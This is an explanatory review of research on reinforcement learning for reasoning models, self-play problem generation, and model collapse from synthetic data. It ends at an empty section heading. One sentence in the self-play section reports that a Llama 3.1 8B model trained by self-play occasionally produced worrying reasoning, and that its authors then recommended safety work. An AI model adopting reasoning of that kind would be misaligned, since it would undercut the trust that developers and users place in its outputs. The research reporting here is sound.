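*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a base model, a version given supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, and a version with further RL. Each model tried each of 60 AIME problems 640 times. SFT raised pass@k substantially, while RL did not raise it further and made the final answers much less varied. For any two of the models, each solved some problems that the other did not, so every stage of training brought losses as well as gains. The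 RL model left more problems unsolved than the SFT model.

The SFT answers came from a much stronger model and so contained new information, which means the result does not show that SFT generally expands what a model can solve while RL does not. Yue and colleagues found the same advantage for distillation. The 8,192-token limit in the comparison by Deng and colleagues may also have cut off some long solutions.

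Lower entropy explains only part of the narrowing. According to a survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), earlier work by Cui and colleagues linked RL's gains to the fall in entropy and inferred a ceiling on performance. They related performance R to entropy H by R = −a·exp(H) + b, where a and b are constants for a given model and data set. As H approaches zero, R approaches its ceiling of b − a, and the model can't improve further by lowering its entropy. But when Yue and colleagues raised an RL model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts at each problem (large k). A higher temperature can't easily restore a solution that has become extremely unlikely.

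### Evidence that RL can add new abilities

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can learn to solve new problems even as the total number it can solve falls. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on MATH for 20 epochs and tracked the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of these, mostly early in training, but later lost the ability to solve a larger number of previously solvable problems.

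One explanation is that RL mostly trains the model on problems it can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably already close to 100%. Further training can make the model more reliable but can barely raise pass@256. By the end of training, 64% of the training weight was on problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

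To test this, the team trained only on problems where all eight rollouts were wrong. GRPO provides no training signal on these problems, so they used a different rule that makes each wrong answer less likely. This raised pass@256 above the original model's on the harder benchmarks, while training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it.

The result is more convincing than the count of newly solved problems, which is sensitive to chance. If the original model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts. It then has a 40% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 256, even if the model has not changed.

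One way to act on this is to reward pass@k instead of pass@1. A small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that amount. For k = 16, this factor is 0.076 for problem A in the earlier example and 11.8 for problem B, so B gets about 156 times the weight. Yuan and colleagues adapted this idea to the small number of rollouts in training. In their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), problems with zero, one, two or three correct rollouts out of eight get weights of 6.0, 2.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and training skips problems with four or more.

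| Training | MATH: pass@1 | MATH: pass@256 | AIME 2025: pass@1 | AIME 2025: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| BBG | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

BBG kept most of the gain in pass@1 without the loss at 256 attempts. But this result is stronger evidence that developers can prevent narrowing than that RL expands what a model can solve. On two other benchmarks, pass@256 barely changed after BBG, staying at 78.5% on one and rising from 80.9% to 81.1% on the other. The 10-point rise on AIME amounts to three problems. Stopping training early also recovered part of the loss at 256 attempts and lowered pass@1 only slightly.

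In experiments by Lee, Kim and colleagues, rewarding answers for looking different failed to preserve different approaches. A pass@k reward depends instead on whether at least one of k attempts is correct, so there is little to reinforce until the model finds a correct answer.

The POPE experiment provides some evidence that the model gained new ability on the training problems themselves. After RL without hints, the model solved many more of the problems it had initially failed. But the untrained model also solved a few of them when it tried again, so some were already within its ability.

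Hu and colleagues suggest that the starting model may explain why studies disagree. They cite a 2025 paper in which models trained with RL wrote solutions that the base model did not. They also describe experiments with artificial reasoning tasks, in which RL helped models combine skills in new ways after SFT had taught each skill separately, but not after SFT on complete solutions. If this applies to ordinary problems, RL can help a model do more by combining skills it already has, but it is a poor way to teach missing ones.

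### Telling sharpening from new ability

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a test of whether RL extends the limit of what a model can solve. It does if the trained model solves problems that it couldn't solve before training in the same large number of attempts. If pass@1 rises but pass@k at large k stays the same or falls, RL has mainly shifted probability toward solutions the model could already find.

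In a fair test, each model should use the sampling settings that suit it best, and the scoring should not penalize the base model for formatting. Yuan and colleagues accept a correct answer in any of the boxes a model writes, because some apparent gains from RL come from learning where to put the answer. Researchers also need to use one set of attempts to identify the unsolved problems and another to test models on them, and to check that the reasoning is valid.

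The meaning of a pass@k result also depends on k, the number of attempts allowed. Apple's self-distillation raised pass@5 by 18 points without any information about which answers were right, so a gain at small k is weak evidence of new knowledge. With enough attempts, even random typing would solve any problem. A base model that solves a problem once in a million attempts needs about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of success. If RL raises that rate to 50%, it has technically only shifted probability, but for practical purposes the model has gained an ability.

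A model's internal representations could provide separate evidence. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) concludes that RL changed which answers models produced but not how they represented arithmetic errors internally. This supports the sharpening view, though a model could learn to combine steps in new ways without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

Most of the pass@k experiments used math problems and models with no more than 32 billion parameters, often trained on a few thousand problems. They show that narrowing is a risk when RL keeps training a model on problems it can already solve, but they provide much less evidence about longer runs that keep adding new problems, where the model would have more chances to combine its skills in new ways.

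## What happens when a model also writes its own problems?

A model can improve by writing problems and then training on its own attempts to solve them, a method known as self-play. The gains often last only a few rounds, because the model writes more and more problems of the same few kinds. In systems with no outside check, the answers it treats as correct also become less accurate. Gains last longer when human examples, documents, unsolved problems or a memory of earlier problems influence what the model writes.

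### The self-play loop

The idea comes from game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess settle who has won, but a language model has no such rules for most tasks, so it needs a source of answers as well as a source of problems. One round usually has four steps:

1. A model acting as the proposer writes problems.
2. A program, a document or a vote among sampled answers supplies the answer to each problem.
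3. A model acting as the solver tries each problem several times.
4. RL rewards the solver for matching the answer, and the proposer for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time.

As the solver improves, the proposer stops earning rewards for familiar problems, so it has to write harder ones. The main difference from DÉJÀQ's evolving archive is that the model there earns rewards only for solving problems, not for writing them.

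### Running code to get the answer

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one model both to write problems and to solve them, and let a program supply the answers. Each problem consists of a short program, an input and an output. The solver must predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits the input and output.

For example, the proposer might write a function that adds up one copy of each number in a list, with the list 3, 3, 4 as input. Python runs the function and returns 7, so the proposer doesn't need to supply the answer. The system discards programs that fail to run. To encourage variety, each prompt includes some of the model's earlier problems and an instruction to write a different one.

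Although all the training problems involved code, average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 15.2 points for its programming version. Average gains across mathematics and programming increased with the size of the programming model, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B, trained the same way, occasionally produced reasoning that worried the team enough to recommend work on safety.

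Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, found that the problems got harder during training and that the model's entropy fell. As in the pass@k debate, the original model caught up with the trained model when both had many attempts, but its lead was not statistically significant.

### Taking a vote instead

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes the program. It starts with two copies of a base model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn. While the proposer trains, the solver answers each new problem several times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. The proposer's reward is highest when about half of the solver's answers agree, and it is reduced somewhat if a problem's wording resembles others in the same batch. The proposer then writes a new set of problems, a filter keeps those with moderate agreement among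 the solver's answers, and the solver trains on them.

In *R-Zero*, most of the gain came in the first round, when the average mathematics score of Qwen3 4B rose from 42.6% to 48.1%. The next two rounds raised it to 48.4% and then 49.1%. Training the proposer mattered, since problems from an untrained one raised the score only to 44.4%.

Voting works when the solver's errors are scattered but fails when many of its answers share the same mistake. Suppose the solver tries the museum ticket problem, whose answer is 42, eight times, and answers 60 four times by charging everyone the adult price, 42 three times and 54 once. The vote makes 60 the answer key. With GRPO, each answer of 60 gets an advantage of +1 and each correct answer gets −1. Training makes the mistake more common and so more likely to win the next vote, and the solver may apply the same wrong rule to similar problems. The proposer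 gets the highest possible reward because exactly half of the answers matched the key.

The reward therefore favors problems on which the vote is unreliable. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's answer key fell from 79% to 63% as training continued. By then, training was rewarding a wrong answer on more than a third of the problems.

### Choosing the difficulty

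Systems differ in how they reward the proposer for difficulty. The table compares the rewards for a problem that the solver tries eight times. It leaves out penalties for repetition and bad formatting. R-Zero's reward is rescaled to a maximum of 1. Because the true answer is unknown, that reward depends on how many of the solver's answers match its most common one.

| Successes out of 8 | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
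|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Absolute Zero's reward favors problems that the solver can only just solve, while R-Zero's reward and Liu and colleagues' reward are highest for problems it solves half the time. When Liu and colleagues tried all three rewards in their system, the solver's average score was 40.7% with Absolute Zero's, 43.6% with R-Zero's and 44.9% with their own. But when Chae and colleagues gave Absolute Zero a reward that is highest at a success rate of one half, its accuracy fell by 2%.

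The quality of the answer key may explain the conflict. Python calculates every answer in Absolute Zero, so a problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts is probably just hard. When a model supplies the answer, a low success rate can instead mean that the problem is faulty, as Havrilla and colleagues found.

### How the problems narrow

Three studies measured the variety of the problems R-Zero's proposer writes, and each found that it fell as training continued. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured lexical variety using pairs of neighboring words, and the score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. The score then rose again, but the problems were also becoming much longer, and longer problems contain more different word pairs.

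The later problems were also harder. Judged against Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, an untrained 8-billion-parameter model got more of them wrong. Yu and colleagues attribute this to length rather than deeper reasoning, although the error rate alone cannot show which is responsible.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of repetition that R-Zero's penalty misses. In one, the proposer can return to a type of problem that earned a high reward in an earlier round, because the penalty compares problems only within a batch. GPT-4o compared new problems with the three most similar earlier ones and judged 71% of them to be repeats at first and 84% later. The penalty fell over the same period, so variety appeared to be growing.

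The penalty also compares only wording. One problem might give the number of heads and legs in a group of chickens and rabbits, and another the number of vehicles and wheels in a group of cars and motorcycles. They share few words but need the same pair of equations, so the solver practices one skill twice. Problems within each round also became more alike by a measure that compares solution methods.

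*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) measured coverage by sorting the human-written MATH problems into 128 clusters by meaning and assigning each generated problem to the nearest one. The untrained model's problems reached 89 clusters, while R-Zero's reached 65. The ten largest clusters held 61% of the untrained model's problems and 80% of R-Zero's. A single cluster held 951 problems, nearly 50 times the average. Almost all of them involved finding the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another, such as xⁿ + … + x + 1 by x² + x + 1.

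The solver eventually gets worse. When Li and colleagues continued R-Zero for five rounds, the 4B model's average mathematics score fell from 49.1% after the third round to 42.9%, close to its starting score. The 8B model's score fell much less, from a peak of about 54.7% to 53.1%. Narrower problems and a worse answer key could both cause the decline, and this run doesn't separate their effects.

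### Penalizing repetition

R-Diverse adds a memory of problems from all earlier rounds. The proposer loses reward if a new problem is too similar to any one of them, or to all of them on average. The second penalty discourages problems that aren't close copies of any earlier problem but belong to an area the proposer has already covered heavily. Old problems also make up 30% of the solver's training data, so it keeps practicing earlier skills.

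To compare skills instead of wording, a separate coding model solves each problem in Python using generic names, so that both apples and tickets might become x. An embedding model then compares the programs, and the problems about animals and vehicles look nearly identical.

With these changes, scores rose in all five rounds, reaching 52.6% for the 4B model and 56.5% for the 8B model. The 4B model reached 49.6% without the memory and 50.5% without the skill comparison. The share of problems that GPT-4o judged to be repeats fell only from 59% to 53%. Scores rose even though the answer key still came from voting, which suggests that repetition caused much of R-Zero's decline.

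Mishra's method, Prism, directly rewards the proposer for reaching neglected clusters:

reward = g(p) · (1 + 5·exp(−n/m))

Here p is the share of the solver's answers that agree with the vote. The function g is highest at 75% agreement and zero below 50% or above 90%, so an impossible or trivial problem scores zero, however unusual it is. The number n is a running count of problems in the new problem's cluster, and m is the average count across all clusters. The part in parentheses is 6 for an empty cluster, 2.8 for an average one and 1.03 for a cluster with five times the average.

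After four rounds, Prism's problems fell into 107 of the 128 clusters, and the ten largest clusters contained 42% of the problems. The reward was based on the same clusters, which partly explains this improvement. Prism's solver averaged 52.5% across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.9% for R-Zero.

There is reason to doubt that comparison. Mishra says the R-Zero scores come from a new run under matched conditions, but five of the seven are the same, to two decimal places, as scores in Li and colleagues' paper. In a separate test of the coverage reward alone, accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 79.6% to 80.5%, well within the margin of error. Changing the weight in the formula from 5 to either 1 or 8 gave scores below R-Zero's. But Prism increased training time by less than 2%.

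### Bringing in outside text

Yu and colleagues' method, R-Few, adds a small number of human-written problems. They used either 1% (about 2,300) or 5% (about 11,600) of a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. Each time the proposer writes a problem, its prompt includes zero to five of these examples, chosen at random. The solver trains on a mix of human and generated problems of medium difficulty.

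The table shows average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a model that trained on the whole human collection.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| R-Zero | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| R-Few, 1% of the human data | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| R-Few, 5% of the human data | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| SPICE | 51.4% | 55.4% |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3% | 56.0% |

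With R-Few, the diversity and length of the problems stayed roughly steady. The solver also trained directly on human problems with reliable answers, which may explain some of the gain. Developers can also partly control what the model learns by choosing the examples. Human examples from one subject mostly helped the model in that subject, but mathematics examples helped more widely.

In SPICE, one model plays both proposer and solver. As the proposer, it reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents, writes a question and extracts the answer from the passage. As the solver, it sees only the question, so it lacks information that the proposer had. A new passage also brings a new subject.

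At step 50, the proposer used a passage about eclipses to ask for the Moon's diameter, which the text states. At step 480, it used the same passage to write a question about a planet with a moon the size of ours. The moon, at a given distance, exactly covers a star the size of the Sun, and the question asks how far the planet is from the star. The answer key was the passage's figure for the Earth's distance from the Sun, 149.6 million kilometers. The correct result is about 149.7 million, which is close enough for a multiple-choice question, but a number copied from a document may not be the exact answer to a new question.

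In Liu and colleagues' own tests, SPICE raised the 4B model's average from 35.8% to 44.9%, compared with 39.5% for R-Zero and 40.7% for Absolute Zero. Using the much larger Qwen3 32B as a fixed proposer gave 43.0%, so training the proposer alongside the solver seems to help more than making it much larger. In another comparison, the model scored 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them, so more than half of the improvement over the base model came without any documents.

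Researchers have also extended self-play beyond text problems. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role that writes code to draw the pictures the questions are about. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies self-play to models that use search tools, and attributes the poor results of earlier methods on open-domain questions partly to a lack of diverse data. *LongZero* (2026) cites further versions for games and agents.

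### Aiming at unsolved problems

All these methods let the proposer determine what the solver should learn next. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead gave the proposer a goal, which was to help the solver prove 3,323 target statements in mathematics. The proofs were written in Lean, a language that lets a program check them. For each target that the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related statement. The solver tried every target and every new statement eight times per round.

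A third copy of the starting model, the guide, scored each new statement for clarity and relevance to the target. The proposer's reward was the guide's score multiplied by a reward for difficulty, so the proposer earned little for a convoluted statement even if its difficulty was ideal. The guide did not train during self-play, and the team had refined the guide's instructions by reading generated problems and noting their flaws.

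The run lasted 200 rounds. According to fitted curves, the 7-billion-parameter solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets, 7% more than with RL on the targets alone. The solver also proved more of the targets than a related 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. That comparison favors the small model, which had trained on these targets and had hundreds of attempts at each one. The study measures progress on a fixed set of problems, so it doesn't show how well the solver would do on new ones.

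Removing parts of the system showed which ones mattered:

- **No targets and no guide:** The proposer wrote many problems of suitable difficulty, but the solver proved no more targets than with RL alone.
- **Targets but no guide:** The projected share fell to 65.5%. More than 80% of the new statements eventually had conclusions joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length.
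- **A proposer that does not train:** The solver soon mastered everything the proposer tended to write. It still did better than with RL alone, but worse than in the other version without the guide.

Loss of variety in the solver's outputs can also stop the proposer from learning. When the team switched the solver to a common RL method similar to GRPO, the solver's entropy collapsed, and it solved most problems either every time or never. Such problems earn the proposer no reward, so it had little to learn from. Self-play then did no better than the same RL method without self-play.

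### How long the gains last

A "round" can mean very different amounts of training, so the table also gives the number of solver updates where the studies use comparable rounds.

| Method | Source of answers | Length of run | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, as run by Li and colleagues | Vote | 5 rounds, 75 updates | 4B model peaked after round 3, then lost nearly all its gain |
| R-Diverse | Vote | 5 rounds, 75 updates | Still improving at the end |
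| Prism | Vote | 4 rounds, 80 updates | Finished above R-Zero |
| R-Few | Vote, plus human answers | 10 rounds, 100 updates | Leveled off later than R-Zero |
| SPICE | Documents | 640 steps | Improved steadily |
| Self-guided self-play | Lean proof checker | 200 rounds | Still proving new targets late in the run |

The two longest runs both used answers from outside the model, which prevents errors from spreading as they can with voting. Nobody has run R-Diverse or Prism for as long, so it is unclear whether voting would eventually undo their gains.

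However, an outside check doesn't prevent narrowing, because it can establish that an answer is right but not that the problem was worth solving. Lean checked every proof in the version with no targets and no guide, and the problems still didn't help prove more targets.

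## Does training on machine-written text make successive models worse?

Successive models get worse if each one trains only on text written by the one before it, which researchers call model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and later the text itself deteriorates. The decline is much smaller, and can stop, if developers keep the original human text in the training set or keep adding new human text. Both practices are closer to how developers train real models. In a large study by Meta, models trained on a mix of web pages and reworded web pages learned several times faster than models trained on web pages alone.

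The narrowing in self-play came partly from what the systems rewarded. Model collapse needs no reward, because chance alone can cause it.

### Two small calculations

Suppose 0.1% of the documents in a large collection are about beekeeping. A model learns the share of every topic exactly and writes 1,000 documents, and a second model learns the shares from those documents alone. On average, one of the 1,000 documents is about beekeeping, but there is about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none are. In that case the second model gives the topic a share of zero and never writes about it, so no later model trained this way can learn it either.

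If the topic survives the first round, it faces a similar risk in the next one, and the chance that it has disappeared after ten rounds is about 84%. The process does not favor common topics. Averaged over many repetitions, beekeeping keeps its 0.1% share, because the cases where it becomes more common offset those where it shrinks or disappears. But surviving topics can still be lost, and lost topics cannot come back, so eventually only one topic remains. The chance that it is beekeeping is 0.1%. Larger samples slow the loss a great deal. With 10,000 documents per round, the chance of losing beekeeping in the first round is about 1 in 22,000.

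The second calculation is about a quantity that varies continuously, such as the difficulty of math problems. Suppose difficulty follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a given mean and variance (a measure of spread). In each round, a program draws 100 values and fits a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. It then draws the next round's values from the new Gaussian. The fitted variance is on average 1% too small, because the program measures the spread around the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. After 100 rounds, the variance is on average 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original.

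The median run has only about 13% of its variance left, even less than the average. A few runs keep a large variance by luck and pull the average up.

Correcting the 1% error does not solve the problem. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) analyzed a version in which the estimated variance is right on average. The variance averaged over all runs then stays constant, but in almost every individual run it still shrinks toward zero. With 100 samples per round, a typical run loses nearly two-thirds of its variance in 100 rounds.

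### The original experiment

Most of the concern about model collapse goes back to a 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved that both kinds of loss occur in simple models and then looked for them in a language model. They call the loss of rare content early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variance.

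Finite samples are the main cause in their account, as in the two calculations. Errors can also arise because the model cannot represent the data, as when a single Gaussian has to fit data with two peaks, or because the training procedure does not find the best fit.

The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered the model's perplexity on that kind of text from 115 to 34. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the fine-tuned model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced a synthetic data set of the same size, which they used to train the next generation.

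The researchers ran two versions of the loop, five times each. In the first, later generations saw none of the original text. The paper gives the loss in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which probably means perplexity rose by that much. If so, the later models still predicted the articles much better than the model did before fine-tuning. In the second version, every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly.

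Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a very high probability, a sign of narrowing. They also produced some text that the first model would almost never have generated, because errors had accumulated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of church architecture. The next generation listed a St. Peter's Basilica in Rome and another in Buenos Aires, and the fifth wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

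The design probably exaggerates the narrowing. The team generated text with beam search, which makes repetition grow faster than ordinary sampling does, as *Data Feedback Loops* had found. The model was also tiny, and the team decided against training larger models from scratch because of the energy required.

### Replacing data or accumulating it

In the first version of that experiment, each generation's output replaced the previous training data. Real training sets have mostly grown. Llama 1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore studied what happens when data accumulates and each model trains on the original text plus everything earlier models wrote.

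Estimating the mean of a Gaussian shows why it matters so much whether new data replaces old data or is added to it. Suppose every batch has the same size. If each batch replaces the last, every refit adds as much expected squared error as the first fit had, so after 100 rounds the expected squared error is 100 times as large. If the batches accumulate, the batch in round i is one of i batches, so its random error moves the estimate 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. Relative to the first fit's error, the total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this kind of limit to a broad class of statistical models.

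The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the error from the first batch of real data, which counts as round 1.

| What each new model trains on | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synthetic batch from the latest model | 10 | 100 | None |
| Synthetic data from the latest model, one batch more each round | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
| Synthetic data from the latest model, doubling each round | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
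| All data so far, real and synthetic | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

The second row shows that a growing supply of purely synthetic data slows the decline without stopping it. Xu and colleagues proved that to stop the decline, the supply has to grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds. Doubling it each round is more than enough, but round 20 would then need more than 500,000 times as much data as the first round.

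Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. They used TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. In each round, they trained a new model from scratch and had it write a data set of the same size. When they replaced the old stories with the new ones, the loss on the original kind of story rose round after round, and by the eighth round the largest model was writing non-words such as "possibilitant". The loss stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to the old ones instead.

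Models in the second group also trained on more data, so the team ran a control in which the replacement data grew at the same rate. The control models still got worse, though more slowly, as expected from the second row of the table.

The result is less reassuring about rare content. The original data was TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote at a kindergarten reading level, so it had little rare content to lose. Average loss can also stay level while a few rare topics disappear. In a separate test with pictures of faces, the model eventually produced a single face when the data was replaced. When the data accumulated instead, the pictures still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories disappeared, and the error kept rising slowly.

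### How much human data is enough?

If data accumulates but no new human text arrives, the human share falls toward zero. After 100 equal batches it is only 1%. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, asked whether a model can stay accurate under these conditions. They studied models fitted by maximum likelihood to n new samples per round, plus all earlier data. With high probability, the distance between the estimated and true parameters is at most

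C·√(log(4d/δ)/n)

Here d is the number of parameters, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and C is a constant that depends on the type of model. The number of rounds matters only in a separate condition: n must grow slowly with the number of rounds, roughly as a power of the logarithm of that number.

The proof requires the model's probabilities to change smoothly with its parameters, and every possible output to stay possible whatever the parameters are. Barzilai and Shamir also constructed families of models that don't meet such conditions, in which the first model, trained on real data, is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being bad, even though the original data is still in the training set. Accumulating data therefore does not by itself guarantee that later models stay good. However, they designed these families as counterexamples, and they argue that neural networks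 mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately.

A much smaller amount of outside data can help even when nobody keeps the old data. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) studies exponential families, a class that includes many common statistical models. In each round, a model trains on a fresh set of its own samples, with or without a few samples from outside. Without outside data or other constraints, the model ends up producing only a few of the possible outputs. Adding a single outside data point per round can prevent this, no matter how many of its own samples the model trains on. A prior, meaning a built-in preference for certain parameter values, can also prevent it, though in one of the paper's examples the prior failed and outside data was necessary.

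Preventing collapse in this sense doesn't make the model accurate. Suppose a model should learn that a fair coin lands heads 50% of the time. Without outside data, it eventually predicts only heads or only tails. If each round includes one real coin flip, the formula derived by Jangjoo and colleagues implies that the model's estimate is eventually equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The model no longer gets stuck, but it has learned almost nothing about the coin. With 100 real flips per round, the estimate usually stays between 43% and 57%.

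A result from November 2026 covers the situation closest to collecting text from the web, in which new human and synthetic text arrive together and nobody can tell them apart. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, refit a Gaussian each round to all the data so far. They proved that the fitted distribution converges to the true one exactly when this sum grows without limit:

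Σ (real share of the new batch) × (new batch as a share of all data)

With equal batches, the second factor is about 1/t in round t. If 5% of every batch is real, the sum is roughly 0.05 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so 5% is enough, and so is any other fixed share above zero. The real share can even fall toward zero if it falls slowly enough, for example like 1/log t. If it falls like 1/√t, the sum stays below a fixed limit and the model never reaches the truth.

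Even when each batch contains enough real data for the model to improve in the long run, improvement can be very slow. The estimated mean improves at the same rate as with real data alone, apart from a constant factor, when less than half of each new batch is synthetic, but more slowly when more than half is. With 90% synthetic data, the total number of rounds must increase about 32-fold to halve the squared error, instead of doubling. Identifying and removing synthetic text is therefore most useful when it makes up most of the new material.

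These papers look more contradictory than they are because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model avoids collapse if its error stays below some limit, while Turgeman and Tirer require the error to disappear. Accumulation without new human data meets the first definition but not the second, since the error stays at up to 1.64 times its level after the first round. Turgeman and Tirer note that Kazdan and colleagues also found limited damage when data accumulates and unlimited damage when each batch replaces the last.

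A result from Dohmatob and colleagues seems much more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes their work on "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Barzilai and Shamir point out that this work does not involve repeated rounds. The synthetic data comes from one fixed source that differs from reality, so collecting more of the same mixture never corrects the difference. Similarly, if 0.1% of the values in an average come from a source that is 10 units too high, the average settles 0.01 units too high, however many values there are. Improvement stops, but the remaining error may be too small to matter. Developers often use a fixed generator with consistent tendencies, so a small permanent error seems plausible in practice.

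### What the theory leaves out

The beekeeping calculation treats every topic as separate, with a share that depends only on the latest sample. A language model uses the same weights for all topics and usually starts with weights from earlier training, so it may still be able to write about beekeeping after a round of fine-tuning that never mentions it. The calculation probably overstates how fast a pre-trained model loses a topic.

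Other omissions make the theory too optimistic. Most of the proofs assume that the generator samples from its full distribution, but many developers use top-p sampling. Top-p sampling breaks the condition that every output stays possible and removes rare content in every round, even from very large samples. In the TinyStories experiment, the loss rose faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0.

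Many of the simple models are also right on average, so only random sampling error accumulates. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves that training only on synthetic data always leads to collapse, and that a model trained on a mix of real and synthetic data stays close to the original only if the amount of synthetic data is chosen carefully. It leaves systematic errors in learning for later work. Xu and colleagues found that these errors speed up collapse, and that the amount of synthetic data then has to grow even faster to prevent it.

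A topic's share of the output also doesn't always show how much of the original topic remains. In the image experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the most typical bags fell to 57% of their original share in six rounds, although a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags.

None of these theoretical models includes a person who chooses what to generate, rejects bad output or adds text on a missing topic. Developers do all of these things, so the omission matters most when comparing the theory with practice.

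### Repeated training on generated code

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) tested whether filtering is enough to make a closed loop safe. They trained four programming models on their own code for five rounds. In each round, each model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of those programs, and the model trained on the selection for 3,000 steps.

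They compared no filter with two kinds of filter. External checks used fixed rules, one accepting code that Python could compile and the other rejecting programs that were too short or repetitive. With self-scoring, the model wrote 20,000 programs and kept the quarter that it scored as most predictable or rated most highly. The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks. For each kind of filter, it gives the version that did best on this test.

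| Model | Before | No filter | External check | Self-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder 1.1B | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama 7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model lost a large part of its ability under every filter. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs external checks, because the way a model scores its own code changes as the code changes. In the clearest case, the model's scores for its own programs rose while fewer of them were correct. If a model gives the same score to everything it tends to write, filtering by that score is no better than picking programs at random.

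The final scores give only weak support for preferring external checks. Self-scoring did best on HumanEval+ for three of the four models, and on a second benchmark, MBPP+, two models did best with no filter. The external checks were also very lenient. After five rounds, the compile check had raised the share of Qwen's selected programs that ran properly from 33.4% to 89.8%, but a program can run and still solve the wrong problem. The study's main comparison did not include a set of tests for each task, which would be a much stronger check.

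The results also seem to conflict with Apple's finding that one round of training on unchecked code can improve a model. The sampling settings differed, and this study's models were older and mostly smaller than Apple's. Part of the decline may come from long training on a small, narrow data set, whether people or models wrote it. None of the main conditions used human-written code for the same number of steps, so the study cannot separate this effect from that of repetition.

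### One round of synthetic pre-training

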